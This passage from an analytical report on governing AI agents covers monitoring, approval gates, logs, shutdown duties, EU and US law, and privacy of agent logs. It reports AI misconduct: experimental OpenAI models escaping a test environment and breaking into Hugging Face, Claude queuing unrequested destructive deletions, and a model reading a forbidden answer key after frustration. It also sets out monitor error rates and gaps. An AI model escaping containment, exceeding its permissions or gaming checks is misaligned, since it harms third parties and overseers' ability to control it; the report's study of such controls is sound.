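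Many agents don't identify themselves in this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. Only seven agents had stable, published technical details that let a website recognise them, while six looked to websites like a person using the Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, with a digital signature that the website checks against a key OpenAI has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the invoice is genuine or that the firm wanted to pay it.

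These counts may understate what the products can do. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents, and only four companies gave them substantive comments.

Some developers dispute how far agents should have to follow rules for automated visitors. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent called Comet, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant and so need not obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's comparison seems reasonable for reading a web page but weaker for making a payment, because a bank would also want to know if a human assistant was moving the account holder's money.

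A permission check compares each action with a list of what the agent may do. If the firm lets its agent pay existing suppliers up to £5,000, for example, the software blocks a payment of £6,000 or one to a stranger. The scaffolding invoice passes, but a false invoice from a fraudster who had taken over the supplier's email account would also pass if the software checked only the supplier's name and the amount. Eight of the 30 agents in the index had documented limits on their tools and permissions, and nine had no documented safeguards against harmful actions.

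### Monitoring without a log

A real-time monitor checks for signs of trouble while the agent is working. It might flag that the account number on an invoice differs from the one the supplier used last month. The deployer could then hold the payment until the firm confirmed it. Chan and colleagues suggest this response for large transactions, by analogy with banks that suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

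Such a monitor does not have to keep logs. Chan and colleagues compare it with a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without keeping a copy of the chat. When they wrote, some cloud companies already offered business customers abuse monitoring without logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

A company that promises to keep no logs can therefore still monitor, and a careful customer would ask about both. The difference between monitoring and logging gets smaller once the monitor flags something, because a reviewer needs a copy of what was flagged.

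Real-time monitoring requires immediate decisions, so it works best with clear rules such as spending caps and bans on certain tools. It is much less useful against harm that builds up slowly or involves many agents. If the agents of several scaffolding suppliers raised their prices together, each invoice could look normal, and a monitor would need data from all the agents to detect the pattern.

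### Approving, recording and stopping the payment

An approval gate blocks an agent's action until a person approves it. For example, an agent prepares a payment to a supplier, and the firm's bookkeeper gets a message asking her to confirm it. The gate fails if the message shows the supplier's name and the amount but leaves out the new account number. It also fails if she is so used to these messages that she approves the thirtieth of the day without reading it.

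Products differ in which actions need the user's confirmation. Staufer and colleagues found that some coding agents need it before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents need it only for riskier steps such as logging in and paying. ChatGPT Agent asks for confirmation before a checkout, whereas Comet continues by itself once the user has started it.

HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, requires approval by default when a business sets up one of its agents. But its agents can run without approval when a change in the data triggers them. An invoice agent that worked this way could pay each bill as it arrived, without anyone approving the payment.

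Suppose the £4,800 does go to a fraudster, and nobody finds out until the real supplier asks for its money two months later. The deployer's log could show which email the agent opened, what it compared and who approved the payment. The bank's log would show where the money went. An investigator can match the two logs if they include the same identifier. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's records to be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent, and the tool provider's records for understanding what the tool does.

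A log can be anything from a short summary to a complete record. A complete record helps an investigator most, but it costs more to store and analyse, and it reveals more about the people whose emails and invoices the agent handles. Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or just a notice when the user reached a limit. A trace on a screen may disappear when the user closes the window, so it is not necessarily a log.

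Shutting down an agent prevents its next action but can't reverse a payment it has already made. It can also leave a job half done. For example, an invoice may be marked as paid in the firm's books while the money is still in the firm's account. If the agent has started other agents, somebody has to stop those too. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for telling when an agent had created another.

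Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A firm with one faulty payment agent might hesitate to stop it if that also stopped the agents answering its customers.

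The building firm, the software company, the model's developer and the bank each see only part of this task. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem for business platforms in general, where the platform cannot anticipate every way a customer will use an agent and the customer cannot inspect the model that drives it.

Some users download agent software and run it themselves, without going through a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments of these agents, which need a lot of computing power, but this would not reveal a single agent on someone's laptop.

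### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has described how it monitors the agents that write software for its staff. These agents are a sensitive case because some can read the code behind the company's safeguards and might try to change it. Tarre (2026) reported on OpenAI's account in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, published in March by the trade publication IT Brief Australia.

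The monitor is an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI gives it the full conversation, including the employee's messages, the agent's use of tools and the results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model generates while working through a problem. The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the employee wanted or with company rules, and it gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level. OpenAI said the system covered all but 0.1% of the traffic from these agents. The uncovered traffic came mainly from unusual or local set-ups.

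OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended, so it could alert staff to a harmful action but not block it. OpenAI said that faster reviews might eventually allow checks before an agent acts. People saw only the conversations that the monitor flagged, which OpenAI presented as a way to limit how much of its employees' work other staff read.

In five months, the system monitored tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. That is at most about one moderate alert for every 10,000 runs, few enough for people to investigate each one. Tarre does not report how many of the alerts were false. If misconduct is rare, the share could be high, as it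 could be with alcohol sensors in every car.

A low number of alerts could also mean that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others. But employees can report only what they notice, so this mainly shows that the monitor catches fairly visible misconduct. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real work.

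A model used as a monitor may also share weaknesses with the agent it monitors. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can fail in the same ways. This could also be true of an agent and a monitor from one developer.

### Extending monitoring to every agent with tools

The nearly complete coverage applied to coding agents but not to all of OpenAI's research. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, the company had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on internal coding than on research, and had run the hacking test without the safeguards it uses for customers.

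OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. It had not yet reached that goal in August, but it had added monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It also set out what should happen after an alert:

1. The system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes of detecting the activity.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff at any hour. They can end the experiment.
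3. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the page.

Under the third rule, staff must justify continuing the experiment, not stopping it. The fourth would make a monitor work much like an interlock, since the test could continue only if a person responded. Even so, almost an hour could pass before anyone stopped an agent. That may be acceptable for an experiment in a sealed environment, but it would be much too slow for an agent making payments.

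OpenAI says its current system would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. If so, an hour's delay would not have mattered in that case. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident in detail, so it is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

The report also describes auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission. The second model can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

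OpenAI also ran the models in Codex's usual software with its usual instructions, which tell them to stay within bounds. Their tendency to break into forbidden systems fell by more than 99%. A model can still ignore an instruction, though, whereas a permission check can block the action.

Anthropic and Google, two of OpenAI's main competitors, have described comparable controls on their products. In a 2025 statement on safe agents, Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, could only read files by default and had to ask before changing anything. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model the same year, it said that a separate safety service assessed each proposed action before it took place, whereas OpenAI's March system reviewed coding sessions after they ended. But these statements are about agents that customers use, so they don't show whether Anthropic or Google monitors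 its own staff's agents as thoroughly as OpenAI does.

The three companies also publish more than most. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight of their safety topics for only one product, Claude Code. Only Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent and Codex had a system card (a developer's report on safety tests) for the agent itself and not only for the underlying model.

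### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. It has no separate category for agents. High-risk systems include AI for certain uses listed in the Act, in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration, and AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

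An agent that screens a building firm's job applicants would generally be high-risk, while one that only pays the firm's invoices normally would not, even if it did far more on its own. The same general-purpose agent could do both jobs. The Act deals with this partly by giving a provider's duties to a company that puts such a system to a high-risk use it was not intended for.

The Act's terms differ slightly from those used so far. A "provider" develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system in its work. In the invoice example, the software company would probably be the provider and the building firm the deployer.

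| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | provider, through the design | people must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19 | provider | keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer | assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

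Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as detecting risks and checking how the system works after its sale, but for most systems it does not list what the logs must contain. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 14 adds an approval gate for these systems, generally requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

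Article 14 also says that the people overseeing a system should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The bookkeeper who approves every payment has this problem. The law can require a company to warn her about it, but an inspector probably could not tell from a log whether she had read each request.

Six months would be long enough to investigate the false invoice, but perhaps not to investigate harm that takes longer to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff over a long period, whose bias might become clear only when somebody looks at many of its decisions together. Six months is a minimum, and a provider has to keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws can change the period, especially data protection law, which may require a company to delete personal data sooner.

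None of these four duties applies yet. An amending law postponed those for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had not finished the technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself how detailed a log should be and how a complicated agent can come to a safe stop.

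### The American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the attack on Hugging Face led to several bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order developers to use it.

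Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, are offered to outside users and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The company would need to be able to shut the whole system down, and also to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power and disable individual capabilities.

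Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could issue an order if, for instance, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or if its unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by having the company disable a single capability. The company would carry out the order, preserve its operational records and confirm what it had done. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

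"Kill switch" describes this bill more accurately than it described the law on impaired-driving technology in cars, which required no outside control. But the government still could not shut down a system on its own, because the bill gives it no direct access to a company's servers.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to stop a cyberattack immediately using such a law. He also expected companies to do only what the law required instead of competing on safety. His first point is fairly strong if an attack takes hours, since officials would have to learn of it, consult two other agencies and issue an order. But it does not count against the duty to build a shutdown mechanism, which the company could use without waiting for an order.

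The thresholds may be a bigger weakness, because the bill seems to cover only systems that already earn a lot of money from outside users. The break-in at Hugging Face that prompted the bill involved experimental models, so the bill might not cover a similar incident unless its definitions treat an unreleased model as part of a commercial product.

A full shutdown could also affect many agents that had caused no problems. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they studied depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An order to shut down the model behind the building firm's agent could therefore stop invoice payments at thousands of other firms. The bill partly allows for this, since it could require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version.

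The Frontier Act, another bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also require audits and assessments of AI developers.

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals most directly with ordinary agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, announced it on 9 September. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether those actions are an accepted use. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two had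 introduced the bill and that it covered agents inside both government and corporate networks.

None of these bills looked likely to pass soon. WLRN reported in mid-September that the House had a week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown.

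### Standards for agents

In February 2026, without waiting for Congress, NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents and control their access, and asked for comments. If an agent uses an employee's account, it gets all of that employee's permissions, and the log records its actions under the employee's name. Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, provided that banks and other outside services recognise it.

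That depends on common technical standards, which have developed unevenly. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an agent to tools and data. Six, all business products, support Agent-to-Agent, which lets agents from different companies work together. Signed requests also follow a published standard, but only ChatGPT Agent used it. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt protocols that let their agents do more, but less reason to adopt one that helps a website recognise an agent, especially if the website might then refuse to serve it.

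## Whether controls on some AI agents will spread to all of them

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each extended a control from some of their agents to most of them. In March OpenAI's monitor covered the agents that write software for its staff. By 18 November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

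Anthropic extended auto mode, in which software reviews the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, before they run and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode began on 24 March as a trial on one subscription plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans. In October Anthropic said in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would follow within a week.

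Auto mode also replaced Claude Code's default of asking the user before every command and every file change. So an automated interlock spread while a human approval gate became less common, and a forecast has to treat the two separately.

### Applying the six conditions

The table scores three controls on agents against the six conditions of spread. Question marks again show where the answer is doubtful.

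| Condition | Monitoring and logs | Automated blocking | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first group cannot refuse | varies | no | no |
| 2. Adding another case is cheap | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Clear benefit, scattered cost | yes? | yes | no? |
| 4. An amendment is enough | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Somebody gains | yes? | yes | no? |
| 6. Little friction or no organisation | yes? | yes | no |

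An agent has no legal standing to refuse anything, and some US states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI, according to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*. But the burden of a control falls on the business that runs the agent, which waits longer for the work, pays for the checks and may have to let another company's software read its contracts. That business can complain, switch supplier or sometimes turn the control off, as Claude Code users can. The first condition therefore mostly fails. It holds better inside a company such as OpenAI, whose staff cannot easily refuse their employer's monitoring.

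Bargaining power may already affect who gets a control first. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and teams, it left it optional for Enterprise customers and promised to notify their administrators before changing that. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change. That is a sensible reason, but individual subscribers got a week's notice.

Automated controls easily meet the second condition. A hosted agent's actions already pass through the deployer's computers, so nobody has to fit a device. Anthropic describes the extra computing for each check as small, and in August it stopped charging most subscribers for it. Each human approval, by contrast, takes somebody's time, however many agents the firm already has.

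The third condition is harder to meet, because a harm that a control prevents usually leaves no evidence. Anthropic responded by publishing three cases from its own offices. In one, Claude had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Everyone else experiences a short delay, spread over millions of actions. Detailed logs are a less certain case, because the loss of confidentiality can fall heavily on a few users, such as law firms.

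All three controls meet the fourth condition within a single company, because Anthropic could change a default with an announcement. Extending a control to other companies takes a contract, a shared standard or a law.

Anthropic also gains from automated blocking, because an agent that does not stop for approval can work for hours. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more code changes, although the first teams to adopt it may have been more productive anyway. Hardly anyone earns more by interrupting customers for approval, so automated blocking meets the fifth condition better than human approval does.

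The sixth condition depends almost entirely on how much friction the controls cause, since the next group is mostly businesses that can organise. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's automated check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on its employees' work. When an action was blocked, the agent usually found another way to do the job. An approval gate, by contrast, interrupts the user for harmless and harmful actions alike.

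On this scoring, monitoring and automated blocking will probably reach most agents that run on a deployer's servers, while human approval will shrink to a few actions such as large payments. This forecast would be weaker if, in 2029, large deployers were still selling popular agents with no automated check or had gone back to asking users to approve routine steps.

### Starting with the riskiest agents

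Controls on AI agents have more often started where the potential harm is greatest than where complaints carry the least weight, which is where Eubanks and Doctorow expect controls to start. OpenAI first concentrated on coding agents, some of which could read the code behind its safeguards. The EU's strictest duties cover high-risk uses, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost a great deal to develop.

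Airline pilots are a closer precedent for AI agents than prisoners are. The safety reason for recording operators gets weaker as vehicles get less dangerous, and the recorders in cars are much simpler than those in planes. If controls on agents followed a similar pattern, agents that can move money or change security settings would have full logs and fast human response, while an agent that tidies a calendar would get a simple automated check.

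Controls that start with the riskiest agents are still likely to spread to others, but each extension needs its own safety argument, and the controls will probably become lighter as they spread.

Rising capability has the opposite effect. A rule for the few most capable models will always cover only a few, but a rule for every model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network will cover more as cheaper models catch up, even if nobody amends it. This may not take long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the hacking abilities of some freely downloadable models as only a few months behind the best.

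### What OpenAI extended after the July breach

The activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face began in May and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its own customers' data. A model that OpenAI used only for internal research was mainly responsible, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Controls on OpenAI's commercial products would therefore not have covered that model.

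The response grew over four months. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI announced strict controls on its infrastructure. On 26 August it published a longer plan, with limits on network access across its research, more confined test environments, regular automated security tests, more alerts and a central process for responding to incidents. By November the wider monitoring was in place.

The breach gave OpenAI a reason to extend monitoring, and it already had a monitor for coding agents that it could build on. Similarly, Sweden's surveillance law of 2007 extended an old law on foreigners, with terrorist attacks as the reason. After an emergency, the quickest option is to extend a control that already works on one group, even if another measure would deal better with what went wrong.

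Part of the problem was a failure to respond. A security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, and the company missed or failed to act on this and other warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The central response process addresses this failure more directly than more monitoring, which would not have fixed it by itself.

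Congress has moved more slowly than OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act followed the company's first statement within days, but on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. A control can therefore spread across one company after an incident long before it spreads across the industry.

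Controls can also spread without an incident. Anthropic launched auto mode almost four months before the breach became public, and it promoted the new default both as a way to get more work done and as a safety measure.

### Ten thousand alerts a day

Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and that its monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The monitor would raise about 10,090 alerts a day, and more than 99% of them would be false. Most alerts would be false because harmful actions are so rare, the same problem that arose with alcohol sensors in ordinary cars.

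If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs about 840 hours of work a day, or 105 full-time reviewers. On average, each reviewer would find less than one real case a day among nearly a hundred false alarms. The reviewers would also never see the ten harmful actions that the monitor missed.

Extending monitoring from the riskiest agents to all of them creates most of this work. Suppose a small group of risky agents takes 100,000 of the ten million actions but half of the harmful ones. The same monitor would then give these results:

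| | Riskiest agents | All other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Harmful actions | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful actions caught | 45 | 45 |
| False alerts | 100 | 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 31% | 0.5% |

Two reviewers could handle the alerts from the riskiest agents. The company would need more than 100 additional reviewers to catch another 45 harmful actions. Hiring them might be worth the money if each action could empty a bank account, but probably not if most would only delete a draft.

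In practice, companies use more software instead of hiring more people. Help Net Security reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, while people remain responsible for decisions with serious consequences. This makes monitoring every agent affordable, but its effectiveness depends on how well the software sorts alerts, because an alert that is wrongly dismissed has no effect.

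Anthropic's published measurements show the trade-off. Its first, fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The dangerous actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. There were only 52 of them, so the true share missed after both checks could easily be 10% or 30%.

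At those error rates, ten million actions with 100 harmful ones would produce about 40,000 false alarms and 83 correct ones, an even worse ratio than in the illustration. But when auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent tries something safer. In an interactive session, auto mode prompts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one more attempt by the agent instead of taking up five minutes of a person's time.

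*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that conventional monitoring may not work well for agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. The calculation supports this argument when people do the monitoring. Software can keep up with the agents, but somebody still has to check the software, for example by investigating a random sample of the actions it allowed.

### Approving by habit

Approval fatigue occurs when people become so used to an approval gate that they keep accepting requests but stop reading them. The log still records a human approval for every action, but the gate stops fewer harmful actions.

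In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action. The figure in an earlier post was 93%. Users could approve this many requests without being careless if nearly all the requests were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, which better suggests that they pay less attention to permission requests, though they may also reject plans because they would prefer a different design.

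Many users have also found ways around the permission checks. About half of those who regularly run Claude Code from a command line had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Drivers similarly disconnected their seat-belt interlocks in 1974.

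Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

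The testers also did worse as requests accumulated, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation during the session is a plausible reason for this fall, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. It explains less of the overall failure, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or years of clicking "OK" on other software may have already formed the habit.

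Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells agents that people want to leave running. The testers were also not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on real projects. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match auto mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

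Extending an approval gate can therefore weaken it where it already works. Suppose a bookkeeper approves ten supplier payments a day, and her firm then asks her to also approve 90 routine actions by other agents. If her attention fell as the testers' did, she would stop 5% of the dangerous payments instead of 17%. A human would now approve everything the firm's agents did, but the firm would have less protection against fraud than before.

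A firm could avoid this by asking less often and about more important things, such as a whole plan or any payment to a new bank account. It could also occasionally insert harmless test requests, as airport security does with images of fake weapons, and measure how many its staff catch. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says auto mode does not replace that review.

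### Downloaded models and small firms

A deployer's monitor covers only the agents it runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own computers. They can choose whether to monitor it, and they can remove any check that comes with the software. Even if every hosted agent had a monitor, someone planning a crime could use a downloaded one instead, much as a convicted drunk driver can avoid an ignition interlock by borrowing another car.

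A shutdown rule has the same gap. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI already runs on phones, laptops and private networks, so somebody would have to find all of it before switching it off.

A ban on unmonitored models would also have drawbacks. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already begun containing the July attack and using its own open-source models to reconstruct it when OpenAI contacted the company about the breach. A company under attack may not want to send evidence about its weaknesses to another firm's servers, especially if that firm's agents carried out the attack.

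Small firms also limit how far controls spread, because many use hosted agents but have few controls of their own. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running agent immediately. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security products, so it benefits from bad news, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

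A small firm can still get automated blocking from its supplier without doing anything, as Claude Code subscribers did in August. It is less likely to get a tested shutdown procedure from the supplier, because that depends on who in the office can stop the agent and what happens to the half-finished work. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that small companies are also more likely to depend on a single model. They would therefore suffer more if the model's developer shut it down.

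### If agents have interests of their own

So far, people have borne the burdens of these controls. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider whether controls could also wrong the AI systems. Safety researchers confine, watch, retrain and shut down models, and deceive them in tests. Treating a person or an animal this way would need a strong justification. If some AI systems have interests, or come to have them, treating them this way might need one too. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension is real and moderately strong, but not that safety work should stop.

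*AI Welfare Risks* argues that AI systems may have welfare in the near future and that restricting their behaviour could harm them, which puts welfare in partial tension with safety.

This objection seems stronger against interlocks than against logs. An interlock could frustrate an agent that wanted something. Monitoring usually harms people by making them afraid or ashamed, or by creating a record that somebody later uses against them. It is unclear whether an agent could feel fear or shame, but a record could still lead a developer to retrain the agent or shut it down. If those were harms, monitoring would contribute to them.

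One reply is that safety and welfare often require the same measures. The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that the choice between them is false because many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. It accepts that some tensions are real but warns that focusing on them could lead people to overlook measures that serve both aims. This is a good reason to look for such measures, but it doesn't settle what to do when the aims conflict, for example when a safety test works only if the model doesn't know it is being tested.

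Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has questioned the tension on other grounds. According to the forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, he argued in a podcast that a takeover by AI could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. If so, controls that prevent a takeover might benefit AI systems as well as people. That would support strict controls on the few agents that could contribute to a takeover, but it would give little reason to log every action of an agent that books hotels.

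Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, reply that safety researchers have their own reason to care about welfare. They define "functional welfare" as welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. A model could have it without feeling anything. In their experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B, rejecting the model's answers increased several signs of frustration and made it more likely to break rules. The share of cases in which it read a forbidden answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Further training on the model's own narrated solutions reduced both the signs of frustration and the rule-breaking.

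The results are preliminary and come from one model, but they may matter for interlocks, because an agent that is repeatedly blocked also receives a series of rejections. If blocks had the same effect as the rejections in the experiment, an interlock could stop one harmful action and make the next more likely. This is speculative, because the experiment rejected answers rather than actions, but it would be easy to test. The possibility also gives deployers a reason to hand over to a person after a few blocks, as auto mode does.

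Jhaveri and colleagues want developers to track functional welfare as part of monitoring, and to test models after a run of failures as well as in a fresh state. Their reply to the welfare objection would therefore make monitoring more detailed, because developers would record signs of an agent's internal state as well as its actions. Researchers would also have to frustrate models on purpose, which Long, Sebo and Sims would have reason to question if the frustration turned out to matter morally.

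## How controls on AI agents come to record people

A deployer that logs everything its agents do will also log much of what their users do. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of the agents' activity passes through one company. A person who runs her own errands leaves separate records with a pharmacy, a bank and a landlord, but if an agent runs them for her, its deployer can see them all.

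### One day in an agent's log

Suppose a teacher has a personal agent that can read her email and calendar, use websites and pay from her bank account. Its log for one day might contain these entries:

| Time | What the agent did | What the entry reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 07:50 | moved a staff meeting that clashed with an appointment at a fertility clinic | she is probably having fertility treatment |
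| 08:05 | renewed a prescription for antidepressants | her medication and home address |
| 12:20 | found £212 in her account and asked her landlord for ten more days to pay the rent | she is short of money |
| 12:45 | filled in a loan application | her salary and debts |
| 17:30 | summarised an email from her sister about a divorce | her sister's private life |
| 21:10 | wrote to a trade union about a complaint against the head teacher | a dispute at work |

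The log combines records that are otherwise held separately, such as the pharmacy's record of the prescription and the bank's record of the £212. A lender or the head teacher could learn far more from it than from any single entry. Keeping only the times and the names of the services would not hide much, because the list would still include a fertility clinic, a pharmacy, a lender and a trade union. The full log also includes the teacher's sister, who only sent an email and may not know that an agent read it.

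Chan and colleagues note that agent logs may count as personal data under European law. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act assumes companies gather data at definite moments for definite purposes. An agent keeps collecting data and carries it between parts of life that its user would keep separate, so no single original purpose limits later uses. Without such a purpose, function creep is also harder to recognise. Koops defined it as a change in a system's proper activity, which is hard to identify for an agent that does many kinds of task.

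Controls on agents can lead to records of people by four routes, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Route | How it leads to records of people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | logs hold users' data, and courts can demand it | documented, though for a chatbot |
| Identity | tying an agent to a responsible person requires a check on that person | proposed; wide use is conjecture |
| Tools | employers record staff while supervising agents, or to train them | documented at OpenAI and Meta; reuse of agent-monitoring software on staff is conjecture |
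| Argument | complete logs of agents make unlogged human work look like a gap | conjecture |

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

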